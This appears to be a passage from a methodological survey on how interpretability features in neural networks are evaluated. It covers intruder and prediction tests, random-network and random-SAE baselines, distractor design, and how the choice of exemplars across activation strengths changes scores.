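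Raters would probably do well on intruder trials built from any one of these lists, but Bolukbasi and colleagues didn't run any. They had two annotators look at each set of ten sentences and note any property that several of the sentences shared. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether the ten were the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (an arbitrary mixture of all 768 neurons), or a random draw.

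| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections, so neuron 221 was not unusual. The random directions are an even stronger reason not to treat a clear theme as a sign of having found something special. Their top sentences had themes just as often, though there was no reason to think those directions had any meaning in BERT.

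### Why an arbitrary direction can have a theme

Bolukbasi and colleagues think the sentences furthest along a direction in BERT's activation space can share a topic even if the direction doesn't represent that topic. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours with a common topic. That topic tends to differ between the four collections because they occupy different regions of the space. A simple classifier could usually identify which collection a sentence came from by its activations.

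The researchers checked the first part of this explanation by comparing the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two sets of distances overlapped by 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for directions without one. The difference is statistically significant, but both overlaps are tiny, so it is hard to say how much of the illusion this explains.

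Annotators also imagined some of the patterns. One reported about 0.5 patterns per set and another reported 1.6. But imagined patterns can't be the main cause, because both annotators rarely saw a pattern in random sentences.

Some directions in BERT keep part of their meaning from one collection to the next. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether each of 915 common tokens became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within one collection, this was true of 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It was true in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, compared with about 0.5% if the collections had nothing in common. Most of the patterns found in one collection therefore don't hold in all the others.

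The obvious remedy is to test a unit on several collections, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend. Their study covers one fairly old model and only the sentences that activate a unit most strongly, so it doesn't show how often the apparent meaning of SAE features changes in the same way. But a researcher who draws every exemplar from one narrow collection can't detect such changes at all.

### Features from networks that have learned nothing

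In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis reported areas of the salmon's brain whose signals predicted the photographs' emotional content. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a similar check for neural networks, which is to run the whole analysis on a network with random weights and see whether it still returns a result. If it does, the same result from a trained network is poor evidence that the network has learned anything.

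Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for SAEs. They took Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on several versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model with every weight replaced by random noise, matched to the mean and variance of each original table of weights
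- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the tokens)
- the model as it was before its first step of training
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random numbers each time a token appeared, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

They sampled 100 features from each SAE and graded them by fuzzing and detection. Both scores depend on a written description, and the study included no intruder test. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Random versions of the smallest models scored noticeably worse than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed as model size increased.

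A random network can produce describable features because the text it receives is already full of structure. The word "trainers" always enters as the same list of numbers. Random weights scramble that list, but they scramble it in the same way every time, so the word leaves a recognisable trace wherever it appears. Suppose an input is **x** = *D***z**, where the few non-zero entries of **z** record which patterns are present and the columns of *D* are their directions. Multiplying by a random table of weights *W* gives

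*W***x** = (*WD*)**z**

The directions change from *D* to *WD*, but **z** stays the same, so an SAE can still look for the patterns in **z**. Real networks also contain non-linear steps, and Heap and colleagues found signs in small simulations that random layers can make activations look even sparser. They don't settle which effect matters more. The control fits the general explanation, because the scores collapsed once a word no longer had a consistent embedding.

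One feature from an untrained model fires on "trainers" in passages about a tennis club, medical simulators and running shoes, though the model has learned nothing about any of these. A rater who saw "trainers" marked in four passages and some other word marked in the fifth would easily pick out the intruder. Intruder tests are therefore probably open to the same objection, although somebody would have to run them on a random network to be sure.

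Such features differ from many of those in trained models in how many tokens they respond to. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy

*H* = −Σₜ *p*(*t*) log *p*(*t*)

where *p*(*t*) is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *t* in its strongest examples. With logarithms to base 2, a feature that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In the random models, features with higher entropy tended to get lower scores. The trained models also had features that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions, which is what one would expect of a feature that tracks a meaning rather than a word. An average score for the whole SAE hides this difference.

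Heap and colleagues don't conclude that SAEs find nothing real in trained models, and they note that Karvonen and colleagues, working with chess, found SAEs much better at extracting meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Language may be unusually prone to the problem because a rare word often lines up with a concept, while a chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

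For images, Fel and colleagues used a different standard. They counted CRAFT as having passed because the concepts it found in a random network were based on colour and differed drastically from those it found in trained networks. This shows that CRAFT's output depends on what the network has learned, but it doesn't show that the random network's concepts would get a lower coherence score.

### Random parts in a sparse autoencoder

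In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the network unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version, they froze the decoder, which holds the features' directions, at random values. In another, they froze the encoder, which determines when each feature fires. A third, "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at or above 0.8.

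This third version is more restricted than it sounds. The network's activations at the layer studied have 2,304 dimensions, and in a space that large, random directions are almost always nearly at right angles. The SAE had 73,728 features, but the chance that any of them could reach a given direction was below one in 10³¹⁵. If the network stores its concepts as particular directions, the soft-frozen decoder almost certainly can't contain them.

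Korznikov and colleagues graded 200 features from each SAE with a form of detection, which again relies on descriptions rather than intruders. For each feature, they used 100 passages, half of which activated it. The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88, so features can be easy to describe even when their decoder directions are not the network's own.

For coherence, though, the frozen encoder is the more relevant comparison. The examples a rater sees depend on when a feature fires, and the encoder could still learn this in both versions with a restricted decoder. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, on a test where guessing gives 0.5. Random encoders therefore produce some describable features, but far fewer than trained ones. Bolukbasi and colleagues found themes in 82% of random directions, but their annotators saw only the ten strongest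 sentences, whereas the descriptions here also had to fit weaker activations.

Random baselines do not "match" trained SAEs on every measure. With three training runs per setting, the trained SAEs were significantly better at reconstructing activations in all 30 comparisons. They were also better in 21 of 30 comparisons on a test of whether a single feature can identify a concept such as a profession or a language. The description scores of 0.90 and 0.88 came from one run each, which is too few to tell whether they really differ. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

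Beating a random baseline is a low bar, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, because several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well. For example, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond SAEs* that two SAEs trained on the same data with the same settings can learn substantially different dictionaries if they start from different random values. Raters might find the features in both dictionaries coherent, but this would not help anyone decide which dictionary, if either, describes the network.

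### Coherent but unimportant

A concept can also be real, stable and easy to recognise without making any difference to the network's output. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of asphalt in photographs of police vans. Asphalt appears in almost all of these photographs, so ACE finds a coherent group of asphalt patches. But the asphalt is not important to the classifier's prediction, while the "Police" lettering is. An intruder test can't reveal this difference, because raters would spot an intruder equally easily in a group of asphalt patches or lettering patches.

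To find out which concepts matter, researchers have to change something inside the network and watch the output. ACE does this with a score called TCAV, which is the share of a class's images for which nudging the activations towards a concept makes the class more likely. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues then tested these rankings by removing the five most important concepts from photographs. The classifier got wrong more than 80% of the images it had previously got right.

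Fel and colleagues argue that TCAV is unreliable because it depends on very small changes, to which large networks respond noisily. CRAFT makes larger ones. It multiplies the amount of each concept *i* in an image by a random number *M*ᵢ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and runs the rest of the network to get an output *Y*. The importance of concept *i* is its total Sobol index:

*S*ᵢ = E[Var(*Y* | every *M* except *M*ᵢ)] / Var(*Y*)

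The numerator is the average variation in the output when only concept *i* changes and every other concept is held fixed. Suppose the output for "police van" were 3*M*₁ + *M*₂, where *M*₁ scales the lettering and *M*₂ the tyres. The lettering would have an index of 0.9 and the tyres 0.1. Asphalt isn't in the formula, so its index would be 0 however coherent its patches were.

### Coherent but unhelpful

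Fel and colleagues used an existing test of explanations to check whether coherent concepts from ACE and CRAFT help people understand what a classifier does. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images along with its predictions and an explanation of each prediction, then predicted the classifier's output for seven new images without explanations. The usefulness score is their average accuracy divided by that of people who trained without explanations, so a score of 1 means the explanations made no difference.

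In the first of three tasks, the classifier separated huskies from wolves using a biased shortcut that participants could discover. The second task involved leaves that untrained people find hard to tell apart, and the third involved a classifier's mistakes on red foxes and kit foxes. For comparison, the table includes the best of six methods that produce heatmaps of the important pixels.

| Task | ACE | CRAFT, concepts only | CRAFT, with concept heatmaps | Best ordinary heatmap |
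|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 1.15 | 1.38 | 1.53 | 1.34 |
| Leaves | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.15 | 1.13 |
| Red foxes and kit foxes | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

ACE's concepts, which had scored almost perfectly on the intruder test, helped a little on the first task and hardly at all on the second. On the third task, with the foxes, people who had seen them were right only 47% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 60% for people who had seen no explanations. CRAFT did better than ACE on every task, but it also failed on the foxes, as did all the heatmaps. Explanations of this kind may not work on that task at all.

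The comparison with the intruder test is limited because the usefulness test involved different classifiers and images. Ghorbani and colleagues ran the intruder test on concepts from 100 classes of everyday photographs, and nobody measured the coherence of the concepts that failed to help in the usefulness test. The results show that a method with an excellent coherence score can produce unhelpful explanations, but not that the unhelpful concepts were coherent.

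### What a coherence test can still support

Supporters of coherence tests can fairly reply that they never claimed so much. Ghorbani and colleagues proposed coherence as one of three requirements, along with importance and the requirement that each example mean something on its own, and said that even these might not be enough. Paulo and Belrose's claim is about whether people can tell when a feature fires. They acknowledge that scores based on predicting activations from a description are "entirely correlational" and may miss a feature's effects on the model's output. Their intruder test has the same limitation, and they report no random-network control for it.

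A low score is also useful, because it gives researchers a reason to hesitate before naming a feature. Raters who can't find the intruder have not seen a theme in the examples. The BERT and random-network results don't weaken this conclusion, because they concern examples that look coherent. But the raters may have missed a pattern that a specialist would see, so a low score doesn't prove that the network has no pattern.

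Given this reply, we can still claim that people can recognise what a feature's examples have in common, at least in the collection they came from. That may be enough for someone who wants to browse or search documents. We can also still make some comparisons between SAEs trained on the same network, provided that the higher score doesn't simply come from having more features like "trainers".

Coherent examples alone don't show that a network learned a concept during training. A researcher would at least need to show that random networks score lower, and preferably that the feature responds to a meaning expressed in several different words. Showing that the network uses the concept requires an experiment on the network's output.

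Even those experiments need controls. Korznikov and colleagues tried to edit facts by swapping selected feature activations. One such edit would change the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan but leave its answer for the language spoken there as French. Their soft-frozen SAE scored 0.73 on this test, and their fully trained SAE scored 0.72.

Paulo and Belrose describe a more demanding test that connects people's understanding to the network's computation. If people or a judge model can predict when features fire, replacing the real activations with those predictions while the network runs should reduce its performance only a little. When they tried this in earlier work, the results were mostly negative.

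## How the choice of distractor changes the score

A rater who answers correctly may have recognised the concept, or may only have found the distractor easy to exclude. The answer is the same in both cases, so what it shows depends on the choice of distractor.

### One concept and three intruders

Suppose a feature in an image network fires only on dogs' ears. Each trial shows four pictures of dogs' ears and one intruder, which may be a truck, a cat's ear or a dog's paw.

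Nearly everyone will find the truck, whether they think the theme is dogs' ears, "animals", "fur" or "nothing made of metal". The cat's ear is harder. Someone who thinks the theme is ears will see five ears and have to guess, but someone who thinks the theme is dogs will find it without having noticed the ears. With the dog's paw, the person thinking of ears will find the intruder and the person thinking of dogs will have to guess. The table shows how often people with four different ideas of the theme would find each intruder if they guessed at random whenever all five pictures fit their idea.

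| Rater's idea of the theme | Truck | Cat's ear | Dog's paw | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 100% | 20% | 20% | 47% |
| Dogs | 100% | 100% | 20% | 73% |
| Ears | 100% | 20% | 100% | 73% |
| Dogs' ears | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The designer needs both the cat's ear and the paw to tell these ideas apart, and the truck doesn't help with any of them. The average score also depends on how often each kind of intruder appears. If nine in ten intruders were like the truck and the rest were cat's ears or paws, a rater who had noticed only animals would score 92%.

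Most intruders drawn at random from a varied collection are like the truck, because few photographs contain anything close to a dog's ear. They are adequate for testing whether a feature has any theme at all, but they become a problem when a researcher calls the feature "dogs' ears" and cites the 92% as support.

### Right answers without useful examples

In the forced-choice prediction task, the distractor is the new image that activates the unit weakly. A participant can pick the other image because it resembles the strongly activating references or because the distractor obviously belongs with the weakly activating ones.

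Borowski and colleagues learned of the second strategy from interviews in which a few participants said the choice was trivial once they had identified the weakly activating image. This led Borowski and colleagues to vary the references in their second experiment. People who saw a single strongly activating photograph and no weakly activating ones were right 73% of the time, compared with 91% for people who saw nine of each. Adding weakly activating references tended to help. Seeing what a unit doesn't respond to may teach people what it does respond to, or it may let them choose correctly without working that out.

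To separate the two, Colin and colleagues rebuilt trials from the 2023 study of nine networks. They kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of the ranking, around number 25,000 of 50,000, which should contain little or no information about what the unit detects. If participants needed to recognise the unit's pattern to answer correctly, they should then have been right half the time.

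Participants did better than that. For units in ResNet-50, 62 participants were right in 60.0% of 2,480 trials (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%). For units in ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, 46 participants were right in 53.6% of 1,840 trials (51.3% to 55.9%).

In one of the original trials, people can find the answer just by noticing that the unit is not a corn detector. They can see this easily from the weakly activating references, but would find it much harder to say what the strongly activating images have in common.

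The images a unit responds to least can share a theme, probably because researchers often record the unit before the network replaces negative totals with zero, as Borowski and colleagues did. The lowest-ranked images then push the total well below zero, and they may do so because they all contain the same pattern. A participant who notices the corn has therefore learned something true about the unit, but not what activates it.

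Elimination accounts for only a small part of people's success on this task. By the usual correction for guessing, a score of 60.0% means that people worked out the answer in 20% of trials and guessed in the rest, while a score of 53.6% means they worked it out in 7%. With proper references, people scored about 80% on both networks, so the strongly activating images clearly helped them. The control result is a bigger problem for comparisons between networks, because elimination helped more with one network than with the other.

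### Two corrections and two rankings

Zimmermann and colleagues assumed a baseline of 50% for every network, and their participants scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues measured a baseline for each network and subtracted it from that network's score. ViT-B/32 then ranked above ResNet-50, and they concluded that the ranking reverses.

Subtraction ignores how much room each network had to improve. A score that starts from 60% can rise by at most 40 points, while one that starts from 53.6% can rise by 46.4. The correction for guessing in the first section allows for this, and it still works if a measured baseline *b* takes the place of 1/*m*:

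*k* = (accuracy − *b*)/(1 − *b*)

For ResNet-50 this gives (0.83 − 0.60)/0.40, or 0.575. For ViT-B/32 it gives (0.80 − 0.536)/0.464, or 0.569.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Score with strongly activating references | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| *k* with a baseline of 50% | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| *k* with the measured baseline | 0.575 | 0.569 |

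So ViT-B/32 leads after subtraction, ResNet-50 leads if the baseline is 50%, and the two are almost level after rescaling.

The two corrections measure different things, and either can be useful. The difference in points measures how much the strongly activating images added to people's accuracy. The rescaled figure estimates how often people recognised the unit, assuming that elimination works equally often for units they recognise and units they don't. That assumption may well be false. If elimination mostly works on units that people would have recognised anyway, rescaling lowers the score too much, and more so for ResNet-50, where elimination was more common.

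Sampling error is a further reason to doubt the reversal. Zimmermann and colleagues collected about 2,500 answers per network, so ViT-B/32's lead of 3.4 points after subtraction has a standard error of about 1.9 points. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.3 to 7.1, and would be wider if it accounted for each participant giving many answers. ResNet-50's original lead of 3 points was no stronger evidence of a real difference, and Zimmermann and colleagues had treated the differences between their networks as too small to matter in practice.

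The 6.4-point gap between the two baselines is much more certain, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. The control is therefore good evidence that 50% is the wrong baseline and that the right one varies between networks, but it tells us very little about which of these two networks people understand better.

Colin and colleagues responded by dropping distractors and instead asking people to click on images or write descriptions. A less drastic solution is to keep the distractor but make it harder to rule out.

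### Matching the category

The same group had already tried this in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), first released as *Local vs distributed representations* (2024). The paper compared single neurons in ResNet-50 with concept directions that the factorisation method CRAFT extracted from the images that activate those neurons.

They worried that a neuron for fish scales would respond most to photographs of fish and perhaps least to photographs of dogs. Participants could then solve the trial by telling fish from dogs, without noticing the scales.

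Their first experiment used the ordinary task. For the second, they took the ImageNet labels of a unit's strongly activating references. They then searched the 400 images that activated the unit least and looked for ten with the same mixture of labels, to use as nine weakly activating references and a distractor. When they couldn't find ten, they moved one level up in WordNet, a database that groups words under broader terms, and searched again. A terrier, for example, could then match any other dog.

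| | Ordinary task | Categories matched |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT directions | 83.5% | 85.1% |
| Single neurons | 78.8% | 76.2% |

The matching made little difference overall. Neither its average effect nor the widening gap between directions and neurons was statistically significant, with 138 participants in the first experiment and 133 in the second. The one visible exception was in the last block of layers, where people's scores for single neurons dropped sharply. A category shortcut should matter most there, because neurons close to the output are more likely to respond to whole classes of object.

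These results don't show that the shortcut is harmless, because the matching often failed. A neuron that responds strongly to fish will have few fish among the 400 images it responds to least, so the search has to use a broader category. If that category is as broad as "animal", participants can still sort fish from dogs. Colin and colleagues looked through the trials and concluded that the control was only partly successful.

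Matching may also have made some trials easier. People would learn more about a scale detector by comparing nine fish whose scales are visible with nine fish whose scales are hidden than by comparing them with nine dogs. This might be why the score for CRAFT directions rose slightly, although so small a change could be due to chance. The experiment changed the references and the distractor together, so it can't separate the two effects. Matching only the distractor would have tested elimination more cleanly.

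The neuron scores also give reason to be cautious about small differences between studies. Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83% for ResNet-50, while Colin and colleagues got 78.8% on nearly the same units with nearly the same task. That gap is larger than the one between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 that the baseline correction was supposed to reverse.

### A rule that reads only the marked letters

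The clearest example of a shortcut in an intruder test comes from work on proteins. Biologists write each type of amino acid as a letter, so a language model can read a stretch of protein as text. Jedryszek and Crook ran 5,640 intruder trials on 141 SAE features from one layer of Boltz-1, a network that predicts protein structures.

Each trial had five windows of 33 residues. Four were centred on places in different proteins where the feature under test fired most strongly. The intruder was centred on a place where a different feature fired most strongly, in a protein that supplied none of the tested feature's windows. Some residues in every window were marked. Besides the residue letters, the judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, saw each protein's name and up to five database notes about nearby sites, such as a binding site.

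The judge found 34.3% of the intruders, compared with 20% for guessing. Jedryszek and Crook counted a feature as interpretable if the judge was right at least half the time, and 17 of the 141 features passed.

They then wrote three simple rules that used only the identity of the marked residues. The best rule picked the window whose mix of marked amino acids differed most from the others and found 36.3% of the intruders, slightly more than the judge. A second rule, which first grouped the amino acids into nine chemical classes, found 35.1%. A third picked the window that lacked the most common marked residue and found 32.6%. Of the 17 features that had passed with the judge, 16 also passed with the first rule.

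Two methods can get similar scores in different ways, so this alone doesn't show that the judge relied on residue identity. Better evidence comes from 150 trials in which the intruder's most common marked residue matched that of the genuine windows. The identity rules were right in only 1% to 2% of these trials, far below chance, because they pointed to one of the genuine windows instead. The judge was right in 15.3%, no better than guessing, compared with 34.6% in the other trials of the same features.

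With only 150 trials, the 95% confidence interval for that 15.3% runs from about 10% to 22%, so the judge may have had a very slight ability to read the context. The instructions may also have lowered its score, because they directed the judge to look for the simplest explanation first, starting with amino-acid identity. The judge might have done better with another prompt, as might a biologist, but Jedryszek and Crook didn't test human raters.

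They don't regard all these passes as mistakes. A feature that fires on nearly every tryptophan is a tryptophan detector, and a judge that notices the marked tryptophans has understood it. The problem is with features that are more specific than the shortcut. One of the 17 fires only on the amino acid histidine, and about half of its firings fall within a three-residue motif found in enzymes called kinases. In the proteins that contain the motif, it fires on no other histidine. The marks in a typical intruder fall on other amino acids, so a judge can pass by noticing histidine without noticing the motif. A cruder feature that fired on histidines anywhere could get the same score.

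Jedryszek and Crook propose matching intruders on residue identity whenever a test is meant to measure whether the judge recognises biological context. For the kinase feature, the intruder would have a marked histidine that lies outside the motif and doesn't activate the feature. Like the cat's ear, this intruder would share the obvious property with the other examples, so the judge couldn't use that property to pick it out.

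### Cues from the highlighting

The comparison between the judge and the rules would mean little if the marks revealed which window is the intruder. As the first section described, randomly placed marks do reveal it, because every genuine window has a mark in the middle and the intruder usually doesn't.

Jedryszek and Crook therefore copied marks onto the intruder from one of the feature's own windows that didn't appear in the trial. If that window had marks on residues 15, 17 and 18, the intruder got marks at the same positions, whatever letters were there. The positions of the marks then no longer revealed the intruder.

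The transplant leaves the underlying residues unchanged, which may help explain why residue identity was such a strong cue. The copied marks land on whatever residues occupy those positions, so for a histidine feature they will usually land on something other than histidine. A trial can therefore be very easy even when the shape of the highlighting gives no clues.

One small cue remained in the marks. The spare window could come from a different part of the feature's activation range than the four genuine windows, and so have noticeably more or fewer marks. A rule that picked the window with the most unusual number of marks was right 24.2% of the time. The judge seems to have used this cue. It was right in 48% of the 898 trials where the intruder's count stood out most, and in 32% of the rest. Jedryszek and Crook estimate that the cue added about three percentage points to the judge's overall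 accuracy. Over all trials, the best identity rule was right 36.3% of the time and the judge 34.3%. Without those 898 trials, the gap widens to 37.1% against 31.7%.

They also ran a control in which all five windows came from different features, so there was no theme to find. The judge picked the designated intruder in 17% of 120 trials, about what guessing would produce. This control is a useful check on the judge, but it couldn't have exposed a fault in the highlighting, because none of those windows had transplanted marks. The rules that see only the marks are a better test for such a fault. They also take little compute, since they need no language model.

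### Random, same-class and matched distractors

The studies so far suggest three broad ways of choosing a distractor:

| Distractor | Example for dogs' ears | What a correct answer suggests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A truck | The exemplars have some visible theme | Whether the rater's idea is far too broad |
| Same class | A dog's paw | The theme is narrower than the class | Whether the concept extends beyond the class |
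| Matched on a likely confusion | A cat's ear | The rater can tell the concept from that alternative | Any other confusion |

The usual intruder for SAE features of text is close to random, since Paulo and Belrose don't require it to resemble the exemplars. Their score is therefore best read as evidence that people can tell a feature's texts from ordinary text. It is weaker evidence that people can tell those texts from similar ones that don't activate the feature.

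CRAFT used same-class intruders, which prevent raters from relying on the class to find the intruder. But because all five images show the same class, the test can't establish whether the concept is confined to that class. Raters may be able to tell a chain saw's engine from its blade without knowing whether the same concept covers a motorbike's engine.

A matched distractor is the strictest choice, but the designer has to know what to match. A designer would choose a cat's ear, for example, only if they already suspected that the feature detects dogs' ears. Matching therefore gives up part of the intruder test's main advantage, which is that nobody has to describe the feature first. Proteins are an exception, because the data include the identity of every residue and a program can match on it automatically. For images or ordinary text, a designer could instead use an embedding model to find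 the inputs that are most similar to the exemplars but don't activate the feature.

Using several kinds of distractor and scoring each separately would tell a researcher more than a single average. If raters find 95% of random intruders and 40% of matched ones, they have seen a theme but can't tell exactly what it includes. The average, 67.5%, could just as easily come from a feature that people recognise moderately well in every kind of trial.

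### When a matched distractor becomes unfair

The more a distractor resembles the exemplars, the more likely it is to be an instance of the concept itself. Suppose a feature labelled "dogs' ears" responds to any pointed, furry ear. A cat's ear used as the distractor would then be an instance of the concept. A rater who correctly sees "pointed ears" will find nothing out of place and have to guess, while one who wrongly believes the theme is dogs will pick the cat's ear and be marked correct. The designer therefore has to check how the feature responds to the intruder and not rely on the feature's label.

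Something similar happened in the 5.8% of Jedryszek and Crook's trials where the feature fired somewhere in the intruder. Most of those trials involved features that fire very often, and for one feature they made up 22 of its 24 trials. These trials barely affected the judge's overall accuracy, probably because the transplanted marks rarely fell where the feature had fired. With matched intruders, such overlaps would be more common and could reduce accuracy more, since the marks would fall on the kind of residue that the feature tends to fire on.

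Checking that the feature does not fire on the distractor is not always enough, because what counts as firing depends on a threshold. Jedryszek and Crook counted a feature as firing when its activation reached 60% of its maximum. One of their features fires on under 3% of all leucines at that threshold, but on half of them at a threshold of 15%. A leucine below the 60% threshold could therefore still activate the feature fairly strongly, and a rater who had correctly worked out "leucine" could not tell it from the others. Requiring the distractor's activation to be close to zero fixes this.

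For some features, even that won't produce a fair match. The tryptophan detector fires on 97.7% of tryptophans at the usual threshold and on nearly all of them at half that, so almost none are left to serve as intruders. Failure on those few wouldn't show whether the rater had understood the feature. The kinase feature is a much better candidate. It fires on only about 4% of histidines even at the lower threshold, which leaves plenty to use as intruders, and in about half of its firings the rater can see a motif that explains the difference.

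Zimmermann and colleagues faced a related problem when they made the prediction task harder by using new images with less extreme activations. This might be unfair if a unit responded to one pattern at the top of its range and another lower down, because reference images from the top wouldn't help people answer questions about the second pattern. The researchers found that activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, and took this as a sign that the harder images belonged to the same kind of behaviour. This is only partly reassuring, because a unit that responds about equally to cats' faces and the fronts of cars could also have a single smooth peak.

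Even on fair matched trials, a low score can mean either that the feature has no boundary anyone could recognise or that these raters can't see the kind of difference involved. To find out which, researchers can give the same raters equally hard trials on a concept with a known boundary, such as hand-picked dogs' ears with a cat's ear among them.

Jedryszek and Crook's controls show how easily this step can fall short. On 20 features known to track single amino acids, the judge found 97% of the intruders, so it could read the letters. On six features chosen for matching structural or functional labels, it averaged 48%. But the three that reached 50% also fired mostly on one amino acid, so the judge could have found their intruders by amino acid identity too. Until a judge has passed some trials that can be solved only from context, its failures on matched intruders can't be attributed to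 the features.

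## How the choice of examples changes the score

The exemplars in a trial are a small sample of the inputs that activate a unit, and researchers often choose the inputs that activate it most strongly. People recognise most units more easily from these inputs than from weaker ones, so this choice can raise the score substantially.

### From the strongest firings to the weakest

Suppose the feature for units of measurement fires on 1,000 tokens in a million. Those firings can be sorted by strength and split into deciles of 100 each. Weak firings usually far outnumber strong ones, so the deciles cover very different ranges of strength. The lowest might run from just above 0 to 0.2, the fifth from 1.0 to 1.3, and the highest from 5 to 14. Someone who reads only the ten strongest examples sees 1% of the firings, all from the top of the highest decile.

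The few examples that activate a unit most strongly may account for very little of what it does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off the channels of ResNet-50 one at a time and measured how the network's accuracy and prediction error changed on each of 50,000 images. For each channel, they ranked the images by how strongly each one activated it, then calculated how much of the total change came from the top-ranked images.

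| Strongest images counted | Share of all images | Share of the channel's effect |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 31% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 77% |

An image in the top 100 has nearly eight times the effect of an average one, but there are so few of them that almost all of the effect comes from other images. The top 10% of images account for 12% of the effect in the first layer and 39% late in the network. Oikarinen and Weng added up the changes regardless of whether they helped or hurt, so tiny incidental changes on thousands of images also count. This may overstate the role of the weaker activations.

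### Harder trials with the same references

In their ordinary prediction trials, Zimmermann and colleagues took the strongly activating references from a channel's top 180 photographs, out of more than a million, and the strongly activating new image from the next 20. They later repeated the experiment on ResNet-50, and on a version of it trained on 400 million web images, with the strongly activating new image taken from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the channel's activations. They also moved the weakly activating image towards the middle but kept the same references.

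People were right about 80% of the time in the ordinary trials. Their accuracy dropped sharply at the 99th percentile and kept falling as the new images became less extreme. With synthetic references, it was close to the 50% expected from guessing after the first step. Almost every unit became harder, but the size of the drop depended little on how easy the unit had been in the ordinary trials. A unit that looks very clear from its top images may therefore be hard to interpret from less extreme ones. Only 63 of the 80 units were the same at every level of difficulty because of an oversight, but accuracy on those 63 alone shows the same decline.

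More than 10,000 photographs activate the channel more strongly than one at the 99th percentile, so the first step is a large one in rank, although Zimmermann and colleagues describe it as only a slight increase in difficulty. If feathers appear in 0.5% of photographs, a perfect feather detector ranks all of those above the 99th percentile. The photographs at that percentile then contain no feathers, and even someone who knows exactly what the channel detects has no basis for choosing between them. The drop is therefore good evidence that people can't learn from the top images how a channel responds to most photographs, but weaker evidence that they had misunderstood what it detects.

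### Why a single peak is not enough

Zimmermann and colleagues cited a single smooth peak in the activations as evidence against the objection that weaker activations might reflect a different behaviour. This evidence came from 15 randomly chosen channels in GoogLeNet, but the harder trials used two other networks.

Even testing the right networks wouldn't answer the question, because channels that look equally coherent at their highest activations can behave differently at lower ones. Oikarinen and Weng describe a channel in ResNet-50 itself that responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Another of their channels responds mostly to birds at all activation levels, but the kind of bird changes with the level. Two examples can't show how common either case is.

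La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, looked for such changes with a search program. It divides a neuron's non-zero activations into clusters by strength, then finds the combination of labelled concepts, such as "cat OR dog", whose image regions best overlap the regions where the neuron is active at each strength. The combinations differed between clusters. La Rosa and colleagues warn that a method restricted to the top 0.5% of activations could dismiss a neuron that has a recognisable pattern at lower activations, or accept one that has no such pattern there.

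The single-peak reply therefore doesn't answer the objection. But the objection doesn't justify relying on top images, since a person who has seen only the skiing has not understood a channel that also responds to dogs. It does mean the references may be at fault. An experimenter has to show people examples of weaker activations to find out whether they can make sense of them.

### Exemplars from one band at a time

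In each trial, Paulo and Belrose drew the examples of an SAE feature from a single decile of activation strength. Human raters scored 78% in the top decile and 64% overall, so they averaged about 62% in the other nine if all ten deciles counted equally. A test that used only the strongest activations would have overstated the overall score by 14 points.

Both the human raters and a judge model that graded 1,800 features were least accurate in the weakest deciles, but still well above chance. Accuracy on the features with the best overall scores stayed above 75% even in those deciles, while accuracy on the others fell more steeply. Some of that difference arises because Paulo and Belrose grouped the features by average accuracy across the deciles, and a feature can't average more than 80% if raters do badly in several of them.

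This decline looks much gentler than the one for image channels, partly because raters who see weak exemplars can look for whatever those have in common. The weak exemplars also come from a higher percentile here. The average feature in these SAEs fires on only 0.1% of tokens, so even its weakest firing ranks in the top 0.1%, whereas a photograph at the 85th percentile for an image channel may contain no trace of what the channel detects.

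### An intruder from the same feature

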